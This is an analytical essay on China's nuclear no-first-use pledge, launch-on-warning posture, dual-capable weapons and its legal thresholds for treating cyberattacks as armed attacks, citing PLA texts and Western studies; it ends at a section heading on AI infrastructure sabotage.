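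On June 16, defense ministry spokesman Chen Xi repeated the no-first-use pledge when a reporter asked about China's growing arsenal, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). On October 16, the anniversary of China's first nuclear test, disarmament ambassador Li Chijiang told a UN General Assembly committee that the policy "has not changed and will not change", according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He also called for early talks on a mutual no-first-use treaty. Li Zhaoxing had likewise said the policy would not change after Zhu's remarks 21 years earlier.

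Washington has shown no interest in such a treaty. American allies in Asia lobbied against a no-first-use policy when the Biden administration consulted them, because they feared it would weaken the protection they rely on. China can therefore propose the treaty at little risk of having to sign it. That makes the proposal useful to Beijing as diplomacy, though it may also be sincere.

### Why an adversary may doubt a sincere pledge

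American officials have openly scorned the pledge. In 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of the command that controls US nuclear forces, told Congress that he "could drive a truck through" it. Richard may have thought that Beijing was lying, but an American planner who believed the pledge was sincere could still prepare for China to break it.

An American planner who is 95 percent sure that China would keep its no-first-use pledge even while losing a war over Taiwan still can't ignore a one-in-twenty chance of a nuclear attack on American forces or cities. The planner will want missile defenses, dispersed bases and perhaps some way to destroy Chinese missiles before they launch. Chinese officers who see these preparations will worry about their own deterrent and ask for more missiles at higher readiness, which the Americans will take as a reason to trust the pledge less. Zhao describes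 a similar relationship, in which each government considers its own measures a response to the other's.

Another difficulty is that the officials who repeat the pledge at the United Nations can't bind the people who might break it, perhaps years later and in the middle of a disaster. The officials are calm and have every reason to mean what they say, but they may not even know what they themselves would do in a disaster.

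Chinese officials treat American assurances with similar suspicion. Mount writes that most American defense officials regard starting a nuclear war as virtually unthinkable, and many therefore believe the United States already has a no-first-use policy in practice. Beijing sees that Washington refuses to promise this and plans accordingly. Mount concludes that declarations by either side would have little effect on how the other prepares for war.

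He puts more weight on what a country does with its weapons. For decades China stored its warheads at central sites, away from the missiles. In a war, crews would have had to move the warheads out and fit them before firing, and an enemy who attacked first might have destroyed many of them in storage. A country that planned to start a nuclear war would be unlikely to accept that disadvantage, so the practice was better evidence of China's intentions than another statement would have been. Many mobile missile units still store their warheads this way from day to day, but the United States believes part of the force is now at higher readiness.

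## When a non-nuclear attack might be treated as nuclear first use

In a war over Taiwan, American aircraft might destroy a row of Chinese nuclear missile silos with conventional bombs. China would lose part of its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Under the plain wording of its 1964 pledge, it still could not use nuclear weapons, because nobody else had used one. Some Chinese strategists think the pledge might not bind China in that case, though they don't propose dropping it or adding an exception. They can argue that the American attack already counted as first use, because the bombs did what a nuclear attack would have done.

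Under Peng and Yao's concept of a political first shot, China similarly keeps its promise to strike second but counts a wider range of acts as the enemy striking first.

### Why Beijing might leave the answer open

*Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) found that China was allowing "limited ambiguity" about how its no-first-use pledge would apply if the United States used conventional weapons against Chinese nuclear forces. It also concluded that China would keep its strategy of assured retaliation, which requires that enough weapons survive a nuclear attack to do unacceptable damage in return. The paper draws on PLA textbooks, more than sixty articles from a journal of the Academy of Military Science, and interviews with military and civilian experts in Beijing.

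The most direct evidence comes from their interviews with Chinese experts, who indicated that the government had decided how it would respond to such an attack but would not publish the decision. Some thought China might retaliate with nuclear weapons if the attack had consequences like those of a nuclear attack, such as spreading radiation or destroying China's ability to retaliate. Others were less certain, especially about an attack on command posts, which vary in their importance to the nuclear force.

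The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* gives a reason for keeping quiet. It recommends a tactic it calls "expanding thinking", on the theory that "sometimes allowing different people to speak with different voices" deters an enemy better than a single voice would. On this view, the public argument over the pledge in the 2000s helped Beijing even though China kept the pledge.

China leaves unclear whether it would answer a conventional strike on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons. According to Cunningham and Fravel's summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, the main purpose of this ambiguity is to deter such strikes. If Beijing ruled out nuclear retaliation, an American commander who found a Chinese mobile launcher but didn't know whether its missile was nuclear could destroy it, and then others, without much fear of nuclear war. One Chinese expert worried that Washington could keep claiming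 to have mistaken nuclear missiles for conventional ones while it wore the arsenal down. But if Beijing threatened nuclear retaliation for such strikes, it would undermine its no-first-use pledge. The ambiguity lets Beijing keep the pledge while leaving the commander unable to measure the risk of nuclear retaliation.

The evidence for a secret decision is hearsay. Cunningham and Fravel could not interview planners or operators from the missile force, and anyone who knew of such a decision had good reason not to discuss it with American academics.

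Cunningham and Fravel warn that the ambiguity could also make Americans suspect that China would abandon the pledge in a crisis, and so encourage them to plan conventional strikes on its arsenal. Most of the Chinese experts they interviewed strongly doubted that the United States would ever want to attack that way. Most also thought such strikes could not disarm China, because American intelligence would not find enough of its mobile missiles. If they were right, Beijing was accepting more American suspicion to deter an attack it thought unlikely.

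### Nuclear use and nuclear threats in PLA texts

The 2013 textbook also contains strong evidence against a broad definition of first use. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2015), the textbook explicitly rules out a nuclear response to any conventional attack and allows nuclear use only after China has confirmed an incoming nuclear attack. The group used its own translation of the text.

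The same authors warned that a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would weaken its deterrent and leave it in a "passive position". One can consistently believe that China should not respond with nuclear weapons and that the enemy should not be sure of this. But a foreign analyst who reads both the firm rule and the advice about speaking with different voices can't tell how far to rely on the rule.

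An older and more secret text concerns nuclear threats. In 2004 the PLA distributed a classified manual, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, to authorized readers. The Second Artillery was the missile force, which Xi replaced with the Rocket Force in 2016. One section explains how to lower the threshold for "nuclear coercion" when a nuclear-armed enemy with far better conventional weapons is bombing China's major strategic targets and the PLA has no good way to resist. Kulacki (2014), a specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, translated the whole section. It lists four occasions for a nuclear threat:

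1. The enemy threatens nuclear power plants with conventional attack.
2. The enemy threatens targets on which many lives depend, such as large hydroelectric plants.
3. The enemy threatens heavy or medium conventional attacks on the capital, other cities, or political and economic centers.
4. China is losing a conventional war so badly that the nation's survival is in danger.

The missile force would begin with warnings in the media, then stage displays of preparation, and then hold launch exercises. At the highest level of pressure, China could announce which targets it intended to hit. Officers may take these steps only on orders from the Supreme Command.

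These are conditions for threatening nuclear use, and a threat against the United States would not break the no-first-use pledge. But the manual told officers to make sure that the strategic situation "after switching to nuclear attack" would favor China, which could mean that China would carry out the threat if it failed.

Kulacki rejected that reading. Two pages later, the manual limits nuclear attack to "only after the enemy has carried out a nuclear attack against our country". He concluded that the PLA intended a bluff, which might work because so many Americans distrust the pledge. His reading is better because the rule is explicit and the phrase about switching is vague. But crews would make many of the same preparations whether they were bluffing or meant to fire. Kulacki notes that an enemy who saw these preparations might attack first, and that many Chinese experts therefore believe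 their leaders would never choose this option.

The manual is more than twenty years old, but its idea of using nuclear weapons to restrain a conventional enemy may have become more influential. The Pentagon's latest annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), judges that Beijing "probably increasingly" wants its nuclear forces to limit outside military involvement in a conventional war. It adds that this aim makes the forces' purpose in a conflict over Taiwan harder to communicate.

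### Non-nuclear weapons with strategic effects

Some Chinese writers have blurred the line between nuclear and conventional weapons by comparing their capabilities. In the early 2010s, the United States was developing conventional weapons that could quickly hit distant targets. A scholar at the Academy of Military Science wrote that these weapons could achieve "the same consequences as an attack with nuclear weapons", and so keep a conventional war from turning nuclear. PLA writers also speculated that missile interceptors and hypersonic glide weapons might one day form the basis of a strategic balance without nuclear weapons.

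The question of whether a non-nuclear attack might be treated as nuclear first use now extends to cyber and space weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that the PLA considers its ability to launch cyberattacks on space systems crucial to strategic deterrence. The department also expects the PLA to attack satellites, by physical and other means, in any conflict with the United States.

If a precision missile can achieve the same military effect as a nuclear weapon, a Chinese official could argue that firing one at China's silos is equivalent to using a nuclear weapon. But such missiles would also let China retaliate forcefully without using nuclear weapons, as supporters of the no-first-use pledge argued when discussing the Three Gorges Dam. The term "strategic" therefore describes how much a weapon could affect a war, but does not establish that Beijing would treat its use as nuclear.

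### How launch on warning works

Launch on warning raises a different question about first use: does a country use a nuclear weapon when it launches the missile or when the warhead explodes? This didn't matter under China's traditional practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. China could not have retaliated for hours or possibly days, as Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security notes.

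An American missile fired from the Great Plains would take roughly half an hour to reach China. If China had adopted launch on warning, the response would go as follows:

1. A Chinese infrared satellite detects the heat of the rocket within about 90 seconds of launch.
2. An alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes.
3. Large ground radars detect the missile while it is still thousands of kilometers away, which helps confirm the satellite's report.
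4. China's leaders judge whether the attack is real and nuclear, and whether to respond.
5. Crews fire their own missiles before the incoming warhead explodes.

The satellite timings come from the Pentagon's report. Emma Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, cites an estimate by the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen that China's leaders might have only a couple of minutes to deliberate. Deciding this quickly would give China some protection against a disarming attack, because the enemy's warheads might land on empty silos.

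The 2013 textbook describes launching on warning as compatible with the no-first-use pledge. China would have to be certain that the enemy had launched nuclear missiles, but could then fire before they "effectively exploded". If two people are dueling and one pulls the trigger, the other can fire before the bullet arrives and still have fired second. Kulacki (2017), in *Chinese Military Strategy*, reports a conversation in which several of the textbook's authors said that by writing that China "can" launch on warning, they meant only that the pledge permits it, not that China had the capability or planned to use it.

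Other Chinese specialists disagree. Several told Cunningham and Fravel that launch on warning would violate the pledge, and one said that few people in China accepted the textbook's passage. Fu Cong, now China's ambassador to the United Nations, also said that launch on warning would violate no first use when he ran the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, and he urged all nuclear countries to give it up. A senior diplomat's statement has more public authority than a textbook, although diplomats don't design the missile force.

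### How far China has moved

The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and reported that production had slowed, though it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Zhang estimates that China has about 620 now, up from about 290 in 2019. On Zhang's figures, China would have to add about 95 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, twice its average pace since 2019. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) lists about 3,700 warheads for the United States and about 4,300 for Russia.

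Zhang attributes the growth mainly to China's fear that American weapons might destroy many of its missiles on the ground and that American missile defenses might stop some of the rest. The same fear gives China a reason to launch on warning.

China has built about 320 new silos since 2020, and the Pentagon believes more than 100 of them probably hold missiles meant for launch on warning. In December 2024 the PLA fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training center, as it would have to do in a launch-on-warning operation. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, found that China had what it needed for a basic launch-on-warning posture: sensors to detect an attack, missiles ready to fire at short notice, and a command system to connect them. They did not think it had yet adopted that posture.

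Emma Cheng, who worked at an American nuclear weapons laboratory and is not the Heritage Foundation's Dean Cheng, finds continuity in the no-first-use pledge but thinks China is probably adopting launch on warning. As evidence of continuity, she notes that official papers still repeat the pledge, its Chinese critics remain a minority, and missile crews train to launch after a nuclear attack on China, including in radioactive contamination. As evidence of a move to launch on warning, she cites the new satellites, radars and silos, and articles from the Rocket Force's engineering university, one of which calls early warning counterstrike a "new form" of active defense. Despite the pledge's continuity, she thinks China's leaders would probably consider abandoning it if they faced a threat to their existence.

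Some of her evidence could support either conclusion. She names warheads fitted to missiles and higher alert as possible signs that China is abandoning the pledge, and she finds both. A 2024 estimate put the number of fitted warheads at about 24. She reasonably attributes these changes to a wish to retaliate faster, but a missile that can launch minutes after a warning can also launch without one, and satellite photographs of the silos would not show which use China intended.

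Cheng also notes that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* omits the 2013 passage on launch on warning but still calls for high alert. She infers that China wants faster missiles without committing to fire before an enemy warhead explodes. The inference is weak because the 2020 book is from the National Defense University's series, while the 2013 passage is from the Academy's.

### When the warning is wrong

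Launch on warning fits China's no-first-use pledge only if the warning is correct. If China's leaders launched in response to a false alarm, China would start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating. American and Soviet warning systems produced serious false alarms during the Cold War, and a writer in PLA Daily cited cases from 1980 and 1983 when he argued against automatic retaliation.

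The American military guards against this by requiring two different kinds of sensor, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack. China has both kinds, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably lacks a firm rule that both must agree. PLA researchers have concentrated on combining data from many sensors into one quick assessment, sometimes using artificial intelligence.

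Sunlight reflecting off high clouds, for example, might register on a satellite as rocket exhaust. If an officer receives separate reports, he can see that the satellite has detected five missiles and the radar none, which gives him a reason to wait. A program that combines the data might give him only a high probability of attack, and he might not notice that it came almost entirely from one sensor. Combining data can also correct a faulty reading, but it risks depriving the officer of an independent check.

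Richter and Tom acknowledge that they can't determine China's rules with high confidence. Their evidence is mostly technical papers, and engineers who write about faster detection may have no say in how leaders authorize a launch. But they also cite a missile-force research director who won praise for removing security measures that slowed down command.

China could also mistake a real conventional missile for a nuclear one. A Chinese expert argued in Global Times that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, and that countries might feel forced to consider firing first. Richter and Tom doubt that China would launch nuclear weapons on a warning of cruise missiles, because PLA writers connect detecting them with air defense. Leaders would have less time to respond to a ballistic missile and a stronger reason to assume it was nuclear.

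Chinese leaders could still wait for incoming missiles to detonate before judging whether the attack was nuclear. Waiting would be easier than it was in 2014 because China now has a larger arsenal, so more weapons would survive if the attack did prove nuclear. Cunningham and Fravel note that launch on warning would instead require the Central Military Commission to give missile brigades some advance authority to fire. Cheng expects Xi to resist this because Xi wants tight control and doubts the PLA's reliability. If Xi keeps the decision to himself, his staff must reach him, explain the warning and get an order out within minutes.

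### Missiles, networks and satellites with two jobs

Many Chinese weapons can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The best-known is the DF-26, a mobile missile that can reach the American bases on Guam. Cheng cites an estimate of about 216 launchers, half of them with a nuclear mission, and crews can change the warhead in the field. All Chinese aircraft with a nuclear role can also carry conventional weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). Command networks and satellites may also serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

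This overlap could lead to nuclear war without either government choosing it. In a conflict over Taiwan, it might happen like this:

1. China fires DF-26s with conventional warheads at an airfield on Guam.
2. The United States bombs the launchers and their command posts to protect the island. American pilots can't tell which launchers have nuclear warheads.
3. The bombs destroy several nuclear missiles and cut Beijing's contact with the brigade. American jamming also disables a satellite link that carried both targeting data for conventional missiles and warnings of nuclear attack.
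4. In Beijing, these losses look like the opening of an attempt to destroy China's whole nuclear force. Leaders put the silos on full alert, hoping to deter another attack.
5. American satellites see the preparations. Washington fears a Chinese nuclear strike and fires conventional missiles at more command posts.
6. Chinese radar detects the missiles, but the satellite link that might have helped identify them is down. Beijing assumes that they are nuclear and launches before they land.

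China would then have used nuclear weapons first, though its leaders would have thought they were keeping their promise not to. They might have treated the attack on the nuclear launchers as equivalent to first use, or mistaken the later conventional missiles for nuclear ones.

Some experts consider such a chain of events unlikely. The Atlantic Council's *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021) questions the theory that weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles are uniquely dangerous. Most of the Chinese strategists Cunningham and Fravel consulted also thought the risk was low. They expected both governments to keep a war under control, and did not link China's nuclear weapons to an American campaign to blind the PLA's conventional forces. Cunningham and Fravel found this odd, because the same strategists worried about American conventional weapons when they discussed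 whether China's nuclear arsenal would survive.

Their confidence may be dangerous. They assumed that a nuclear war would start only if Beijing or Washington deliberately chose it. A Chinese leader who shared that assumption might find it hard to believe that the Americans had destroyed nuclear missiles by accident.

Either side could still stop at any step. Washington could leave the DF-26s alone and accept more damage on Guam, or Beijing could wait until the last missiles landed. When China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, Beijing would have had to wait, because its crews could not have fired in time.

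## How China classifies cyberattacks

Foreign hackers can stay inside a Chinese power company's network for years without breaking anything. The Chinese government considers such intrusions violations of its sovereignty, and since 2022 it has publicly blamed several of them on American agencies. Its responses to these intrusions are the best available evidence of how it treats hostile acts that don't involve armed force.

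An intrusion can serve different purposes. Suppose an American operator steals an engineer's password. Using it to copy plans of the power grid around Chengdu would be espionage. The operator might also leave hidden software on the computers that control the substations, so that American forces could cut the power in a war, which military writers call pre-positioning. If Washington then used the software to black out the city, that would be sabotage. A Chinese technician who noticed someone using the stolen password could not tell which of these the operator intended.

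### What PLA textbooks teach about networks

The Academy of Military Science's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* states that spying on a network and disrupting it depend on essentially the same techniques, so at the right moment "one need only press a button" to switch from one to the other. It still describes reconnaissance alone as unlikely to start a war, because every country does it and it destroys nothing at first. A Jamestown Foundation study of the book compares this reasoning with China's "salami slicing" in the South China Sea, where each step is too small to fight over but leaves China better placed if war comes.

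The Academy assumed that the United States was probably inside Chinese networks too. It advised the PLA to prepare for a war in which enemies would breach its defenses and its command systems would work only part of the time. Because the Academy considered China weaker than its main opponent in this field, it told the PLA to protect important networks first and "give priority to defense" while also preparing to attack. It hoped to limit the damage to what China could endure.

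They also thought that the PLA could attack a foreign country's civilian infrastructure more freely through networks than with conventional weapons, because the victim would be less likely to escalate. This was a prediction about how other countries would respond, and it doesn't commit China to the same restraint. A Chinese officer could expect Americans to tolerate a blackout caused by a cyberattack and still want to bomb whoever caused one in Shanghai.

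The National Defense University's 2015 edition focuses more on sovereignty. It tells officers to "defend cyber borders" and guard "cyber sovereignty", an idea that the Jamestown Foundation's Elsa Kania had not seen before in a PLA text of such authority. Starting from the Arab Spring, the uprisings that toppled several Arab governments from 2011, it warns that an enemy might use the internet to engineer "societal chaos". In this sense, a foreign website that helped Chinese protesters organize could cross a cyber border without any hacking.

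The university applied active defense to networks more explicitly than the Academy had, so the PLA could attack enemy networks once a war had begun. It also described two kinds of deterrence. At the strategic level, China would demonstrate that it could wreck an enemy's political, military and economic systems. At the tactical level, China would use small cyberattacks to protect national security in peacetime. These attacks resemble the "damaging shots" that Liu Xiaoli's book allows in a crisis, since the PLA would be harming an opponent without considering itself at war.

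The university's 2020 edition revises this book, so the 2015 chapter is a reasonable guide to the ideas in the 2020 edition, though the editors may have changed particular passages on networks. Kania gives the Academy's 2013 book somewhat more weight because the Academy is more directly involved in making strategy.

Some American analysts go further and conclude that China sees no difference between peace and war. Thomas (2020), in *The Chinese Way of War*, a report for the US Army, cites a 2001 article by Yao Youzhi, the coeditor of that year's *Science of Military Strategy*, and Zhao Dexi. As Thomas summarizes it, the article treated non-military struggle as an extension of warfare. He also finds that PLA writers now rely more on the offensive side of active defense, because the first battles in a network war may decide who holds the initiative. But one of the writers he cites for this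 was discussing the moment when armed conflict has become inevitable, and so evidently thought there was a time before it. The Academy's writers also had to distinguish peace from war to judge that reconnaissance was unlikely to lead from one to the other. In their account, the same intrusion can be used in both, so the transition is hard to see but still exists.

### The 2017 breakdown at the United Nations

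International lawyers sort hostile cyber operations by seriousness. An operation may violate another state's sovereignty and, if it is more harmful, may also break the UN Charter's ban on force. The International Court of Justice has reserved the term "armed attack", the condition for self-defense under Article 51, for the gravest uses of force. Software that opened a dam's gates and drowned a town would plainly qualify, while copying the plans of Chengdu's power grid plainly would not. Governments disagree about cases such as a two-day blackout that causes a few deaths in hospitals.

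China agreed in 2013 that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, but there was disagreement over whether to mention Article 51, which covers self-defense. The UN had been discussing the law through a series of small expert groups, which always included the five permanent members of the Security Council. The 2015 group's report avoided the term "self-defense" by noting that the Charter applied "in its entirety". The next group, with experts from 25 countries, failed to reach agreement in June 2017.

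According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), the experts could not agree on three additions to the 2015 text:

- the right of self-defense
- countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, such as hacking back, that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law
- international humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight

Just Security says China was "reportedly" among the objectors to the draft. *Back to Square One*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia, names Russia, China and Cuba. Only Cuba published its reasons. It complained that the draft equated malicious use of computers with an armed attack, and that applying the laws of war would "legitimize a scenario of war".

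China's reasons are known only secondhand. An article in The Cipher Brief reports that Russia and China feared the United States would use an agreed text to justify retaliation for hacking. Chinese officials also said privately that they did not want to commit themselves while China's capabilities lagged behind America's. A Chinese negotiator remarked in 2015 that the United States does whatever it wants and then calls it self-defense. Another Cipher Brief article reports that the objecting states worried that naming self-defense would let the strongest cyber powers answer hostile acts with force.

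Just Security's legal reply is persuasive. The right of self-defense does not depend on the kind of weapon, and humanitarian law limits how both sides fight regardless of who started the war, so acknowledging that it applies does not legitimize an attack. Objectors also argued that nobody can reliably trace a cyberattack. Just Security answers that a lack of evidence may stop a state from acting in a particular case but does not remove its right to act.

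The reply doesn't answer China's political worry. If American forces bombed a PLA hacking unit's headquarters after a blackout in Texas, Washington would find it useful to quote a UN report that a Chinese expert had approved. China's refusal denied Washington that quotation but not the right of self-defense, since, as the first Cipher Brief article points out, the United States does not need an expert group's permission to invoke Article 51.

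### What China has put in writing since

China published two papers on international law in cyberspace in 2021, one in October and one in December, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*. In the first, *China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (2021), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted that the UN Charter's ban on force applies online. It wanted governments to handle the law on going to war "with prudence" to avoid turning cyberspace into a new battlefield, and it called for new treaties specific to cyberspace.

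The December paper, *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, is more specific about lesser violations. China wrote that sovereignty covers the computer infrastructure, data and online activities within a country's territory. It also wrote that unauthorized penetration of another state's networks can be a wrongful act under international law, and that states must not use computers to spy on one another. The ban on spying is stricter than the position of many governments, which consider espionage unfriendly but do not think international law forbids it. China's own intelligence services would break the ban constantly.

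The December paper says much less about force. It notes that a single operation may violate sovereignty, the rule against intervention and the ban on force at once, and that applying the principle to particular circumstances may require "certain contextualization". It gives no threshold for force and does not use the term "armed attack". Under this paper, the American operator who copies the Chengdu plans has clearly wronged China, but the paper does not settle whether China could respond with missiles if the same operator blacked out the city.

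The newest statement, from July, is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). The ministry wrote it for the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cyber governance. The forum grew out of a working group that met from 2021 to 2025, according to WiredGov's *UN Norms*. The paper says that someone has "openly broken" the taboo on cyber warfare and that artificial intelligence is lowering the threshold for conflict. It asks countries to oppose "acts of aggression through cyber means" and to stop sabotaging one another's critical infrastructure, including energy, transport, finance and the defense industry.

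The July 2026 paper's use of "aggression" deserves attention because Zhou Enlai used the word about the American fleet in 1950 and Fu Cong used it about a possible Japanese intervention in 2025. China had already applied it to cyber operations, though. In 2011, China, Russia and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct under which countries would promise not to use networks for "acts of aggression". The 2026 paper is no more precise than that proposal about which cyber operations would qualify, and it doesn't separate sabotage in general from sabotage serious enough to justify self-defense.

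China's record on other kinds of force suggests where its lawyers might set the threshold for cyberattacks. The American law professor Julian Ku finds in *How China's Views on the Law of Jus ad Bellum Will Shape* (2017) that Beijing reads the UN Charter narrowly. It does not count economic sanctions as force, and it criticized the American claim to a right of preemptive self-defense in Iraq. Xu Mincai, a leading Chinese scholar of self-defense, holds that an armed attack must reach a certain "gravity and seriousness" and that planning one is not enough. On Xu's view, hidden software that nobody had activated would probably be closer to preparation than to an armed attack.

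PLA lawyers may be less strict. Ku cites one military scholar who thought that China could act in self-defense against cyberwarfare and even against psychological and public-relations campaigns, though Ku could not tell whether the scholar would apply China's usual limits to such attacks. A scholar at a Chinese military university has argued that each state should decide for itself when self-defense is justified. These views are closer to the 2001 first-shot passage than to Xu's, but they come from individuals. *The Chinese Approach to Jus ad Bellum in International Law and Cyberwarfare* (2024) expects Beijing to keep waiting, but says that frequent and anonymous attacks could lead China to interpret some rules more flexibly.

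### What Beijing gains and loses by not naming a threshold

Beijing has more freedom to choose its response if it doesn't say which cyberattacks it considers armed attacks. If it announced that any blackout longer than a day was an armed attack, American planners could design one to last 23 hours. If they misjudged and it lasted 30 hours, China's leaders would have to use force or be seen to back down. Ku quotes a 2014 report to an American congressional commission, which suggested that China might be keeping its views to itself to preserve "strategic flexibility in a crisis". Cunningham and Fravel's interviews suggested a similar motive for not making clear how China would respond to a conventional strike on its nuclear forces.

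China also avoids setting a rule that others could use against it. Since 2023, American agencies have accused Chinese hackers of breaking into American utilities' networks to prepare for later attacks, in a campaign they call Volt Typhoon. If China declared such intrusions to be armed attacks, it would give Washington grounds to use military force against the hackers. China's official position lets it condemn American intrusions as unlawful without conceding that anyone may respond to them with force.

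According to EU Cyber Direct, a European research project, Chinese diplomats also argue that emphasizing the law of war presupposes cyber conflict and so helps to legitimize it. They object to groups of like-minded countries settling the law among themselves. This is a reasonable complaint from a country that expects to be outside those groups, but China's silence makes the problem worse, because as other governments publish their thresholds, lawyers will cite those statements as evidence of what states accept.

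The greater problem is that an adversary may cross China's line without knowing where it is. An American official who reads the 2013 textbook may conclude that China expects intrusions and will tolerate them. But in a crisis, a Chinese commander who finds one may fear that the Americans are about to attack. Neither the textbook nor the position papers would help the official predict how the commander would react.

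Just Security warned that China and the other objectors had also given up political capital they would need if they ever had to defend themselves against a cyberattack. It suspected that they thought this was worthwhile because they hacked others more often than foreign governments hacked them. Beijing's own hacking accusations make this harder to believe today. They also weaken the argument that attribution is too difficult, because Chinese investigators now announce exactly how many tools an American unit used and sometimes name its employees.

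### The accusations against American agencies

Chinese authorities have publicized a series of alleged American intrusions. In a November 2025 commentary for Beijing Review, a state magazine, Xiao and Cao (2025), in *Toward a fair and secure global cyberspace*, give details of several. Both work at a human rights center at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and neither speaks for the government. Most of the cases concern the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage for the United States. The four most prominent are these:

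| Target | Alleged act | Who Beijing blamed | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, Xi'an (2022) | More than 10,000 attacks with 41 custom tools, and theft of technical data | Tailored Access Operations, an NSA hacking unit | Technical reports and a diplomatic protest |
| Asian Winter Games, Harbin (April 2025) | Intrusions into the Games' computer systems and infrastructure in the surrounding province | The NSA, including three people identified by name | Police wanted notices and a diplomatic protest |
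| National Time Service Center (October 2025) | Data theft from 2022 onward, and attempts to plant code that could disable the center | The NSA | A public accusation and stronger defenses |
| Critical infrastructure in general (March 2026) | Cyberattacks and pre-positioning | The US government | Private complaints and a promise of "all measures necessary" |

Northwestern Polytechnical University does research on aircraft and weapons, so it is an ordinary target for foreign spies, and nobody accused the Americans of damaging it. The Harbin police handled the Winter Games case as a crime and offered rewards for information about the three alleged NSA employees. A wanted notice would be an unusual response to an act of war because it treats the accused as criminal suspects. Since the United States will not hand them over, the notice mainly creates publicity and makes travel somewhat harder for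 them.

The alleged attack on the time center is the most serious of the four. The center keeps China's standard time, and phone networks, banks and power grids fail if their clocks disagree. Xiao and Cao argue that the attack was a use of force. They apply a test from the Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber law by experts whom a NATO research center convened. Under that test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional military attack. When the manual's first version appeared in 2013, a commentator in the PLA's newspaper dismissed it as an attempt to justify NATO's control of cyberspace. Xiao and Cao use its test even though they note that mainly American and NATO experts wrote it.

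They don't apply the test correctly. The failed power grids and disrupted satellite launches they describe would have happened if the center had stopped working, but they don't report that it ever did. They also treat the Americans' use of 42 specialized tools as evidence of force, but using many tools to spy is still spying. On the facts they give, the operation was espionage with an attempt at pre-positioning.

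Although the two scholars say that the United States used force against China, they do not propose that China use armed force in return. They call China's response "a legitimate exercise of self-defense", but suggest freezing assets, barring the people responsible from China, suspending cooperation with the institutions involved, and taking proportionate countermeasures that spare civilian facilities. They also want a multinational body to review the evidence. None of these measures requires an armed attack to justify it.

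In March 2026, a Chinese television station asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools with technology companies to find weaknesses in China's power grids and other sensitive networks. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the United States had been attacking and pre-positioning in China's critical infrastructure since before the development of AI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). She did not identify a facility, date or piece of software.

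Under Godwin and Miller's method, a remark at a press briefing is a weak warning. Mao accused the United States of having already entered the systems that keep Chinese cities running, but she did not mention aggression, self-defense or the Charter. Her remark was milder than those of Chinese officials four months earlier, who threatened self-defense and a "crushing defeat" after Takaichi described a hypothetical war. Beijing seems to care more about Taiwan's status than about the seriousness of the physical threat.

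### Whether an intrusion counts as a first shot

In its December 2021 paper, China called unauthorized penetration of its networks a violation of sovereignty. In the 2001 textbook, Peng and Yao wrote that a country may fire the first tactical shot if someone has violated its sovereignty and territorial integrity. If breaking into a computer on Chinese soil violates both, China could have claimed that right after each of the alleged 10,000 attacks on one university. It did not use armed force over any of them. The textbook passage is therefore a poor guide to how Beijing responds to hacking, although it describes a right, which a government may choose not to use.

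The accusations suggest only that, in peacetime, Beijing has not treated digital intrusion by itself as the start of a war. It responded by publicizing the intrusions, protesting, issuing criminal notices and making repairs. The 2013 textbook would lead one to expect these responses, since it describes reconnaissance as unlikely to lead to war.

The inference depends on a few unusual cases. Chinese officials chose which intrusions to publicize and may have kept quiet about the most damaging ones to avoid revealing weaknesses or having to act. The evidence for the accusations comes from Chinese state bodies and companies that work with them, and the NSA has not acknowledged the operations. If officials exaggerated a case for propaganda, their calm response to it would reveal little about how they would respond to a real emergency.

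China may also have retaliated secretly, since the public record rules out an armed response but not a digital one. Dean Cheng suggests that Beijing could treat quiet network operations as active defense. A PLA unit could, for example, have answered the intrusion at the time center by planting its own software in an American power company. Outsiders who discovered that software would probably count it as another Chinese intrusion, because they couldn't know that Chinese officers regarded it as a counterattack.

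In most of these cases, the Americans allegedly stole information. The attempted planting of code at the time center and the general charge of March 2026 go beyond theft, but Beijing has not blamed either for a blackout, a flood or a death. Beijing's restraint after espionage is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to sabotage.

The timing of an intrusion could matter as much as the damage it does. Chinese investigators say the intrusion at the time center began in 2022, and officials announced it three years later, when China could not plausibly claim that it needed to strike at once to protect itself. If technicians found hidden software in Chengdu's substations while American carriers were approaching Taiwan, the Central Military Commission might have hours to decide whether someone was about to use it. Chinese leaders would have more reason to see the same software as the start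 of an attack during a crisis than in calmer times.

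## How sabotage of Chinese AI infrastructure would be classified

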